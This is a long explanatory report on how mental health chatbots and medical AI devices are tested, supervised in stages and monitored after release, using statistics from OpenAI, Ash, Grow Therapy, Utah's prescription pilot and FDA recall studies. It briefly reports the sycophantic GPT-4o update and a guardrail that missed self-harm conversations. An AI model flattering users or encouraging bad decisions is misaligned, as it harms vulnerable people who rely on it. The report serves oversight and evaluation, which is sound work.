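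In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious danger (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations to calm the situation, refuse to give harmful details or suggest safer alternatives. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. It also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs from earlier in the same conversation.

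OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult simulated cases. It reported only the improvements, but these limit how well the earlier version can have done. For example, if the safe-reply rate rose by half, it can't have started above 67 percent, because it can't exceed 100.

| Simulated case | Improvement in safe replies | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|
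| One long conversation, suicide or self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide or self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. In the last column, the improvements are taken as relative to the earlier rate. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier rates were even lower. Either way, before the update, ChatGPT failed at least a third of the tests in which signs of suicide or self-harm built up over one long conversation.

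That is hard to reconcile with the reliability of over 95 percent that OpenAI had reported seven months earlier, which was also for long and difficult conversations. The two sets of tests probably differed. OpenAI designed the May tests around dangers that become clear only gradually, and the October tests may have included more cases where the danger was obvious. A reviewer who sees a figure like 95 percent should ask to read some of the test conversations, since a developer can get a much higher or lower score by choosing different ones.

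The improvements are large enough to matter, but OpenAI measured them in its own tests, using simulated conversations with people in danger. It did not report whether fewer real users came to harm. The summaries can also contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 checks, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a few could be badly wrong despite those averages. A false note that someone is suicidal might make ChatGPT refuse reasonable questions. If the note is missing for someone who is suicidal, that person would be no better protected than before.

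### Which failures a better test would have caught

| Release | Missing from the tests | Time until the maker acted | Could a better test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Coordinated hostile users | Less than a day | Possibly |
| Bing chat | Long sessions | About ten days | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | A measure of sycophancy | About three days | Yes |
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Probably long conversations with people in distress | Unknown, possibly years | Largely |

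A few employees chatting with Bing for two hours each would probably have found its problem with long sessions. Microsoft wrote that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab," which is true of some things it learned that week, such as how many people wanted to chat for fun. But its explanation for not anticipating long sessions is weaker, because it had run earlier versions in public since 2020 and could have checked how long people talked to them.

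Testing the GPT-4o update required a different measurement. For example, testers could have had simulated users say they were about to spend their savings on a plainly bad business idea, then counted how often the old and new versions encouraged them. This would have taken a few hours and required no real users, but someone would have had to decide in advance that sycophancy was worth measuring.

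It is less clear whether better testing would have prevented Tay's failure. Microsoft could have lowered the risk by paying more people to attack the chatbot or offering rewards for finding weaknesses. But this would not have removed the risk, because a company can hire perhaps a few hundred attackers, while Twitter had millions of users who could try different approaches and copy whatever worked.

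Simulated conversations like those of Min and colleagues could have exposed the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards before users encountered it. To learn how often a bad reply leads to harm, OpenAI would still need evidence from real users, preferably gathered while someone is watching closely and can step in.

Close monitoring can catch problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a new model, the company saw unwanted behavior that its tests had not caught, and paused access.

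### The releases that went well

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they do not show that laboratory tests usually fail. Outsiders rarely hear about faults that testing finds and the maker fixes before release, and few people write detailed histories of releases that cause no trouble.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025. If the sycophantic update was among the five and the others went well, the failure rate was 1 in 5. With so few updates, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent, which is too wide to give a useful estimate. The known cases also overrepresent companies that explain their failures. We know more about the GPT-4o failure than about most others because OpenAI published an account of it, and a company that published nothing might look safer.

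Some releases that seem to have gone well may also have done harm that nobody noticed. Santa Clara University notes that some press coverage called XiaoIce a "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot than Tay. It also quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce when heartbroken or after losing a job, and often told it "I love you." XiaoIce may have comforted them, but any dependence on it would have developed slowly and in private, and would not have made the news as Tay's messages did.

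To estimate how often a maker's tests miss faults, a reviewer would need a full list of its releases, with the test results for each one and what happened afterwards. The list should include releases that the maker canceled or delayed because of a test. Otherwise, the estimate would leave out the faults that the tests caught in those releases.

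## Withdraw supervision in stages

A developer can remove supervision in steps instead of moving directly from a study in which staff read everything to a release in which nobody does. Before each step, the developer can check whether the product still needs the help that step would remove.

| Stage | What to measure | What permits the next step | What sends the product back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every output before the user sees it | Outputs they block or correct, by seriousness | Serious corrections are rarer than the agreed limit | There is no earlier stage, so the team repairs the product and restarts the count |
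| Staff read everything afterwards, within hours | Interventions per session, and the share that the automated guardrail also flagged | Interventions stay under the limit, and the guardrail flagged nearly all of those sessions | A serious output that prior approval would have stopped |
| Staff read flagged sessions plus a random sample | Problems in the sample, scaled up to all unflagged sessions | The highest plausible number of missed problems is under the limit, several samples in a row | A serious problem in the sample, or a sudden change in the number of flags |
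| No routine reading | Complaints, alerts and reports of harm | This is the last stage | A serious report, or an update that changes how the product behaves |

The developer should set the limits before starting, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever number it gets. The team will also be tempted to skip the expensive stage in which staff read every session afterwards. But that stage is the best test of the guardrail, because it includes the sessions that the software passed as safe.

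### Why interventions are the measure

While staff are present, an absence of harm may only show that the staff are good at their jobs. Suppose a chatbot writes a dangerous reply in 1 of every 500 sessions, and staff who approve replies in advance stop 95 percent of them. A test of 1,000 sessions would produce two dangerous replies on average, and there is a 90 percent chance that none would reach a user. Without the staff, users would see 20 times as many dangerous replies. The team is therefore more likely to detect the danger by counting interventions, which would average about two in this test, than by counting harm.

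The count overstates the danger because it includes some interventions that prevented nothing, but that is safer than understating it. By this measure, Therabot was far from ready to run without staff supervision, with about 26 interventions per 100 users.

The count can also be too low, because people are bad at watching for rare events. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to do this for more than 30 minutes. They argue that a clinician approving hundreds of mostly good replies will miss the bad ones. A developer can estimate how many are missed by adding known bad replies to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 70 percent, the true number of failures is probably about 1.4 times the number they report.

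### How many sessions a step requires

Suppose the limit is 1 failed session in 10,000. By the rule of three, the team needs about 30,000 supervised sessions without a failure (3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000). If it decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 47,000 sessions, and if it decides to tolerate two, about 63,000.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good products. A product that fails in only 1 of 30,000 sessions, a third of the allowed rate, has just a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a failure. With 63,000 sessions and two failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 65 percent. The team has to choose the rule beforehand, because starting with the shorter test and extending it after each failure would give a bad product several chances to pass.

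The sessions should come from many different users, and a new model restarts the count.

### The Ash pilot

Few developers can keep reading everything for long, so safety depends heavily on whether automated guardrails can take over. Some of the best evidence comes from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults for up to 12 months in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, which they have since updated. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of the company, another holds advisor shares in it, and the fifth has received a research grant from it.

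The researchers recruited people through advertisements on Meta and reviewed 1,808 user records. They removed 563 as possibly fraudulent, 344 people declined, and 56 had technical problems. Of the remaining 845, they excluded 546 on clinical criteria (540 in an earlier version of the paper). Participants had to have at least moderate depression or anxiety, and no psychotic disorder, severe drug or alcohol problem, or active suicidal thoughts serious enough to need immediate referral. They also had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results leave out anyone who quit immediately after an upsetting conversation.

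Average depression scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 after ten weeks and were 9.4 after a year. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to Ash. The researchers classed 57 percent of participants as non-responders.

The safety check covered 7,493 sessions. The guardrails flagged 76 of them (1.0 percent) as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had pointed the user to appropriate help each time. The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crises the software had missed and found none.

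Finding no missed crises in 1,200 sessions allows a miss rate of 0.25 percent, or about 19 missed crises in the roughly 7,400 unflagged sessions. At that rate, the guardrails would have caught 76 of 95 crises, or 80 percent. To show that the guardrails caught at least 95 percent, the clinicians would have had to read more than half of all the sessions.

The check probably doesn't cover the whole year either. At the rates of use Hull and colleagues report, 299 people would have had about 12,000 sessions in 12 months.

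The researchers also tested the model with its guardrails switched off, on ten scenarios involving problems such as delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. It replied appropriately 87.7 percent of the time, which they say is within the range for human therapists. A guardrail designed to detect users in crisis might miss an inappropriate reply, such as one that encourages a delusion.

### What the guardrail missed in 20,000 conversations

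In January 2026 the company published a much larger check, since revised. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, took 20,000 random conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. A separate language model assessed each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read the conversations that this model flagged but the guardrail had not.

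| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the guardrail | 300 | 156 |
| Missed by the guardrail, confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

So the guardrail missed 80 conversations that clinicians thought it should have caught. If all 456 conversations flagged by both the guardrail and the judge were genuine, the guardrail caught 85 percent. But clinicians did not check those 456, and in a separate random sample they agreed with only 6 of the judge's 11 flags. If that proportion held here, the guardrail caught about 76 percent. Both figures are close to the 80 percent that the pilot could not rule out, although the audit also counted milder mentions of self-harm that a crisis check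 might not.

The chatbot offered a crisis line or similar help on its own in 77 of the 80 conversations that the guardrail missed. In one conversation, the user had invented a code of colors and shapes for self-harm. The guardrail didn't react to the coded messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help. The three conversations in which both failed all involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one of them, the chatbot calmed the user down but didn't mention any outside help.

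Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or 3 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. Clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of those conversations. Excluding them raises the rate to 3 in 536, or 0.56 percent, which is still low.

The judge could have missed cases too, so clinicians read another 600 conversations without seeing any of the software's conclusions. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered help in all six. This is the fairest test in the paper, but six cases are very few. Even if the chatbot failed in 39 percent of such conversations, it would have a 5 percent chance of getting six right in a row.

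The researchers raised the judge's threshold after September because the earlier rule sent clinicians more false alarms than they could keep reading. They had some grounds for thinking this was safe, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two votes turned out to be a complete failure. Even so, the company based how closely it checked conversations on how many clinicians were available, which is a warning for anyone planning these stages. A developer should base the number of reviewers on the risk it will accept, and delay the next stage if it can't hire enough.

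Automated guardrails can therefore do much of the staff's detection work, especially when the chatbot itself handles crises well, but they are a weaker substitute for what staff do next. The audit counted a conversation as a success if a crisis line appeared on the screen, whereas Therabot's staff contacted the person.

### A coach that the therapist can switch off

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, has an AI coach that talks to patients between sessions. The company leaves the response to someone who already knows the patient. In a September 2026 report, Scult and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, describe 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

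A second language model checks every message as the patient sends it. If it detects serious danger, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can read their patients' conversations and switch the coach off at any time. Clinicians also review some conversations, mainly those that triggered safety alerts, received low automated scores or were unusually long. They add a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag.

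This is the third stage in the table, with a therapist as backup. The targeting seems to work, since clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations with low automated scores as in the rest. They also found faults that the software had not been set up to fix. It unnecessarily sent people with panic symptoms to crisis services. The coach also favored the patient's side in personal conflicts, partly because it retained so much of what the patient had told it. The company adjusted the alert threshold and shortened the coach's memory.

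The report doesn't give the rate of missed crises, though, which a reviewer would need before allowing less reading of conversations. The size of the random sample would be a useful start. Without either figure, the 350,000 conversations show that the arrangement is workable, but not how safe it is.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is publicly withdrawing supervision from an AI prescription service in stages. In January 2026, it began letting residents renew prescriptions through Doctronic, which charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI checks the patient's identity and old prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

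Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a doctor check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after the fact, and the last phase has only a monthly review, according to Healthesystems. Nonalgorithmic describes the quotas as applying to each group of medicines separately. Separate quotas would be better, because 250 safe renewals of a blood pressure drug are little evidence that renewals of a thyroid drug are safe.

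The company must report every month how often doctors agreed with the AI, on both approvals and refusals, and the state can end the agreement at any time. The AI must show what the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls "consistent safety" before it can move on from the first phase. A reviewer would want a numerical threshold for that standard. Even 250 error-free renewals would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2 percent, and 1,250 would be consistent with one as high as 0.24 percent.

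About three months in, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctors were still authorizing every renewal, so this is very little evidence about the AI's own safety. Their disagreements with the AI are more informative. Fierce Healthcare reported that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI acting alone would send about 16 renewals per 250 requests that a doctor would have withheld.

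Many of those disagreements may be matters of taste. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Cases in which two doctors both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds are more telling. There had been 13 by the end of September, according to company data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarized. By then, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600. The 13 cases are about 0.6 percent of all requests or, if they were all among the completed ones, a little over 2 percent of those. The company has publicly claimed 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

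The pilot has already led the state to remove one drug from the list and ask for better links with patients' health records. Those links may matter more than the size of the first batch. Some of the medicines need regular blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine pointed out that no public information shows the AI can see the results. It can ask patients whether they had their tests, but a patient may not know that a result was bad. Missing blood tests were also the most likely cause of much of the harm from spironolactone in Ontario.

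Doctors' groups object to the later phases altogether. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and wants a doctor to review each renewal as it happens. Eleven members of the licensing board, which learned of the program only after it began, asked the state to halt it. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company still expected in July to move to fully automated refills soon.

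A second Utah pilot, run by Legion, also starts with a batch of 250 requests. Its AI must hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### Safety drivers in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have faced the same decision about safety drivers, who sit in the car ready to take over. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. For years it also required companies to report every intervention, or "disengagement", in which the driver took control or the software handed it back.

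Counting deaths would take far too long. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company's cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than average. Disengagements are much more frequent, but their rate depends on where the cars drive and how cautious the drivers are. A company can improve its figure by staying on quiet streets, so it shouldn't remove drivers in one area based on a count from another.

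California has also sent a company back a stage. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers but let it continue testing with drivers. Regulators can reverse a step much more easily when the rules already define the earlier stage.

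Tesla has removed its monitors from a few cars at a time. It launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began mixing in some cars without one. A chatbot developer could likewise move a random tenth of users to the next stage and compare them with the rest over the same weeks.

### What delay costs

Every stage keeps the product from some people who could use it, and many of them have little access to other care. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that 6.9 percent of people with mental health disorders worldwide get effective treatment, and that the median wait for an American psychiatrist is between 43 and 67 days. In Utah, all but five counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. Someone who can't get an appointment may stop taking their blood pressure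 medicine.

While Ash is held back, people waiting for it may also turn to a more dangerous chatbot. When Stamatis and colleagues sent Ash and six general-purpose models the same prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2 percent of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18 to 52 percent for the others. Ash's maker ran this comparison itself, on 2025 models without the instructions and filters they have in real products, so the true gap may be smaller.

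These are good reasons to move through the stages quickly, but weaker reasons to skip them, because people can use the product while staff are watching. How long the delay lasts depends mostly on how many people the developer is willing to supervise. At the pace of the Ash pilot's first six weeks, 299 users would need about 32 weeks to reach 30,000 sessions. Grow Therapy's patients have that many conversations in less than a month. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or a month's work for about 16 people. A company with hundreds of thousands of users can probably afford that once, though perhaps not for every new model.

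A small charity may not be able to review enough sessions to meet a strict failure limit. It could set a looser one, such as 1 failure in 1,000 sessions, which takes only 3,000 sessions without a failure, and keep reading a random sample for longer afterwards. The looser limit is acceptable only where a failure would do little harm, such as a clumsy reply about sleep habits, and not where it could mean giving instructions for self-harm.

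The argument from unmet need also has a problem, because people with no other help have nobody else to notice when the product fails them. If a Grow Therapy patient gets a bad reply, their therapist can read it, but someone who uses a chatbot because there is no therapist within a hundred miles has nobody to do this. A good record among Grow's patients is therefore least reliable as evidence about the people who most need help. A developer that wants to serve them should include them in the supervised stages from the start.

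## Set up surveillance that can find harm after release

Once staff stop reading every session, a developer learns of harm only if somebody reports it or the developer looks for it. Post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analyzing safety information about a product after it goes on sale, uses both reports and active searches. Medical device makers have decades of experience with it, and waiting for reports has often failed them. Most chatbots and wellness apps have no such system, because the rules for devices don't cover them.

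### How device surveillance works

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain adverse events and product problems, according to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Doctors, patients and caregivers can also report problems voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA receives more than two million reports a year.

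FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device that is already on sale, usually for up to three years, or make such a study a condition of approval. For some devices, hospitals send details of every patient who receives one to a registry, which tracks their outcomes. The public list of recalls is a rough record of which devices turned out to have faults.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
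|---|---|---|
| Reports to MAUDE | Sudden failures with an obvious link to the device, such as a battery fire | Extra cases of something that also happens without the device; how common any harm is |
| Ordered study | The rate of a harm that someone already suspects | Harms that nobody thought to measure; harm to people who drop out |
| Registry | A model that fails more often than similar ones, even years later | Harm that doesn't lead to a recorded event, such as an operation or a death |
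| Recall list | Faults that a maker or regulator has acted on | Faults that nobody noticed, or that the maker fixed in an ordinary update |

### How much harm goes unreported

In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were even less likely to. Congress later required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the share is probably higher now, but nobody knows by how much.

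The evidence for drugs is newer and only a little better. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent unreported, so 20 reports could represent from about 110 to 1,000 cases.

Before someone files a report, they have to notice the harm and suspect the product. Suspecting the product is especially hard with AI, because if software marks a scan as clear and the radiologist then misses a tumor, it looks like any other missed tumor. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 MAUDE reports about AI devices. About a quarter described events that may have been related to the AI, and another third contained too little information to tell.

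A chatbot user's family may not know the chatbot exists. If the user becomes more depressed over several months, they and their doctor have many other explanations to consider before the chatbot.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts can still get useful warnings from incomplete reports by comparing products. They usually use the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of one product's reports that mention a given harm, divided by the same share for all other products.

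Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about mental health apps, and 200 of them concern one app.

| | Reports of self-harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This app | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other apps | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

Self-harm makes up 10 percent of this app's reports (20 ÷ 200) and 1.02 percent of the others' (100 ÷ 9,800). The ratio is 10 ÷ 1.02, or 9.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6.2 to 15.5. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation, and this app easily meets all three conditions.

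However, the ratio is not a rate of harm, because it doesn't include the number of users. Twenty reports are one for every 50 users if 1,000 people use the app, but one for every 50,000 if a million do, and in that case the app might be safer than its rivals.

The ratio can also change while the danger stays the same. If a news story about the app prompts another 60 people to report self-harm, the ratio rises to about 30. If 1,800 people instead report that they can't log in, self-harm reports fall to 1 percent of the app's total and the ratio drops to 0.98, so the warning disappears.

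The ratio also depends on the comparison group. Comparing the app with pacemakers would produce a very large ratio for self-harm, because few people would report self-harm as a pacemaker problem.

A chatbot maker can compare reports about different versions of its own product. If self-harm makes up 2 percent of reports about the old version and 8 percent of reports about the new one, the maker should find out why. It usually can't calculate a ratio against its rivals, because there is no shared database of chatbot harms.

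### What hip registries found

The ASR, a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, shows what active follow-up can add. Its ball and socket were both metal, and as they rubbed together they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy began selling the ASR outside the United States in 2003. A version for total hip replacement went on sale in the United States in 2005 through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial.

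Australia has a national registry that records almost every joint replacement, including the exact model of implant. If the patient later needs a repeat operation, called a revision, the registry links it to the original implant. Staff therefore know how many patients received each model and how many of those implants failed, without anyone having to suspect the implant first.

The registry's statisticians look for models that need revision more than twice as often as others of their type, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. For example, if 1 revision per 100 implant-years is normal, a model with 1,000 implant-years should have about 10. The probability of 21 or more by chance is only about 0.2 percent. Experts then review each flagged model, partly to guard against false alarms, because when hundreds of models are tested, some will have high rates by luck.

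The Australian registry identified the ASR as a problem in 2007. De Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) later published its five-year results.

| Type of operation | Revised within five years, ASR | Revised within five years, other implants |
|---|---|---|
| Total hip replacement | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Hip resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |

A surgeon who had implanted 100 of the total hips would have seen about nine revisions in five years instead of three or four. The extra cases, spread over that time, would be easy to blame on the patients or on surgical technique. Only someone with data from many surgeons could see that the implant was the common factor.

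Surgeons often gave metal hips to younger, more active people, who tend to wear out any implant faster. That could explain part of the gap. It explains the resurfacing result less well, because patients who have that operation are mostly younger and active whichever brand they get.

DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that 12 to 13 percent had needed revision within five years. By then about 93,000 people had received the implant. The registry had identified the problem three years earlier, so most of the delay was in acting on the warning.

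The United States had no comparable national registry at the time. In May 2011, nine months after the ASR recall, the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study them. Ordered studies like these usually begin only when someone already suspects a problem.

Registries can also show who is most at risk. Smith, Dieppe and colleagues (2012) found in the records for England and Wales that 6.1 percent of younger women with a large metal-on-metal hip needed revision surgery within five years, compared with 1.6 percent of those with a small metal ball in a plastic socket.

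This works well for hip implants because a failure usually leads to an operation that a hospital records anyway. Chatbot harm has no similar marker. Death records include suicides, but they don't list which apps the person used. A chatbot maker that wants similar evidence has to collect it by following a group of its own users.

### Recalls of AI devices

Two studies have counted recalls of AI devices in the United States. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, University of Bern, 2026) measured the time from each device's authorization to its recall.

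| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 31, 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%), with 182 recall events | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events in the first 12 months | Median of 458 days |
| Devices without reported clinical evidence | 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the hazard of recall (0.84 to 3.52) |

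Lee and colleagues reached 182 events by counting every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one problem that affected several devices counted several times. The 60 devices averaged three events each. The 43 percent is also a share of events, not of devices. They estimated that only 3.4 percent of AI devices had a recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2 percent within five years.

The two studies also report different numbers of recalled devices. The later cutoff explains little of the difference, because it added only 47 devices and three months. The rules for matching devices to recalls probably matter more. For instance, Lee and colleagues include some recalls that began before the device's listed clearance date, perhaps because an earlier version was already on sale. A study that starts counting at authorization might leave these out.

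Both studies suggest that a maker should watch most closely in the first year or so. But half of the recalls in the Bern study came after 458 days, and a quarter came after about three years, so a maker that stopped watching after a year would miss more than half of them.

The most important claim is that devices without clinical testing are recalled more often. Tinglong Dai, the Lee study's senior author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required trials is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls." Neither study proves this, but it is plausible because most of the recall events in the Lee study involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study might have caught.

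In the Bern study, the interval for the effect of missing evidence runs from a 16 percent lower hazard of recall to a hazard three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no effect. Lee and colleagues' result is statistically clearer, and they adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company. But they did not randomly assign devices to be tested, and a company that pays for a trial may also write better software. Both studies relied on public information, and makers may have done tests that they never published.

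A recall also requires someone to find the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the AI devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their devices are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a problem. A small company's untested software could have the same fault and not be recalled because only three clinics use it.

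The figures also don't cover every correction, because Lee and colleagues left out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls. For a chatbot, that would be nearly all updates. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, served the purpose of a recall, but no recall database lists it.

### Products outside the device rules

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device in the United States depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device, while one sold as help with stress is usually a wellness product. According to the FDA, most mental health apps on the market are wellness products that it has not reviewed. Two apps could therefore have the same conversations with the same kinds of people, but only the maker of the one sold as a device would have to report a suicide attempt.

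Speakers disagreed about this distinction at the November 6, 2025 meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on generative AI for mental health. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the Ash chatbot, argued that wellness products like his can stay low-risk under the existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research center, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The company's later audit supports her on that point, since some Ash users mentioned suicide or self-harm.

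### What the advisory committee recommended

The FDA asked the committee to consider an imaginary product, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The members thought it could reach people who have no therapist or refuse to see one. They also worried that it would miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or change over time without anyone noticing.

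For monitoring after release, they recommended that the maker:

- track whether the chatbot's performance gets worse, especially after updates
- record how much people use it, including overuse
- give both patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events
- check that people aren't using it for purposes nobody has tested.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the maker should collect the same kinds of data after release as before it, and track trends in them. A maker that measures depression one way in its trial and another way after release can't tell whether results have changed.

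The committee also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to report how often the software missed a safety problem. It preferred to start with clinician oversight and proceed in steps. Members saw much more risk in selling such a chatbot without a prescription, and thought this might be acceptable only for people with mild depression. For children and adolescents, they wanted even stronger evidence, including large trials run with specialists, and were very uncomfortable with young people using one without a clinician.

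Speakers at the meeting disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, said models change so fast that developers must keep testing them, with FDA auditing how they do it. Others wanted outsiders to take part. Two speakers from MIT proposed that makers give independent researchers a way to send test conversations to the product, and another group asked for a national registry.

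Jacobson is probably right that only the developer can test every update in time. But a company that decides for itself which conversations count as failures has a reason to count few. Independent testing of a sample would be a cheap check on that, though it could not show what happens to real users. A registry could show this if enough users agreed to join.

### What has followed

FDA had not authorized any generative AI product for a mental health condition when the committee met. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, checked the agency's list of AI devices on September 29, 2026, and still found no such product among its 1,614 entries. The list is incomplete because FDA compiles it from public information, but an authorization this unusual would be hard to miss. In June, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) said FDA did not appear to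 have authorized any generative AI device.

FDA has taken smaller steps. In August it published a discussion paper asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes three forms this monitoring could take: repeating standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. She notes that FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and may need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

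Trading studies for monitoring makes sense only if the monitoring can find the harms the studies would have found. Complaints alone can't do that because so much harm goes unreported. Reading random samples and following users over time might find those harms.

FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO. Under the pilot, FDA can let selected makers offer a device to some Medicare patients before authorization if they collect data on how it performs. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* suggests that makers report adverse events and new risks at intervals, such as every six months. FDA expects them to apply for authorization eventually.

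MedTech Dive reported that two of the first four companies, Limbic and SonderMind, offer mental health products. Limbic's AI voice agent gives 20-minute therapy sessions by phone to people with depression or anxiety. SonderMind's app is not meant for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Limbic's clinicians review the sessions, get real-time alerts and can take over. A low rate of harm would partly reflect the clinicians' work, as in the Therabot trial, so FDA should ask how often they stepped in.

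### Reporting duties in the European Union and California

Some makers must report harm even if FDA's rules don't cover their product.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers of medical devices, including AI ones | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 days for a death | May 26, 2021 |
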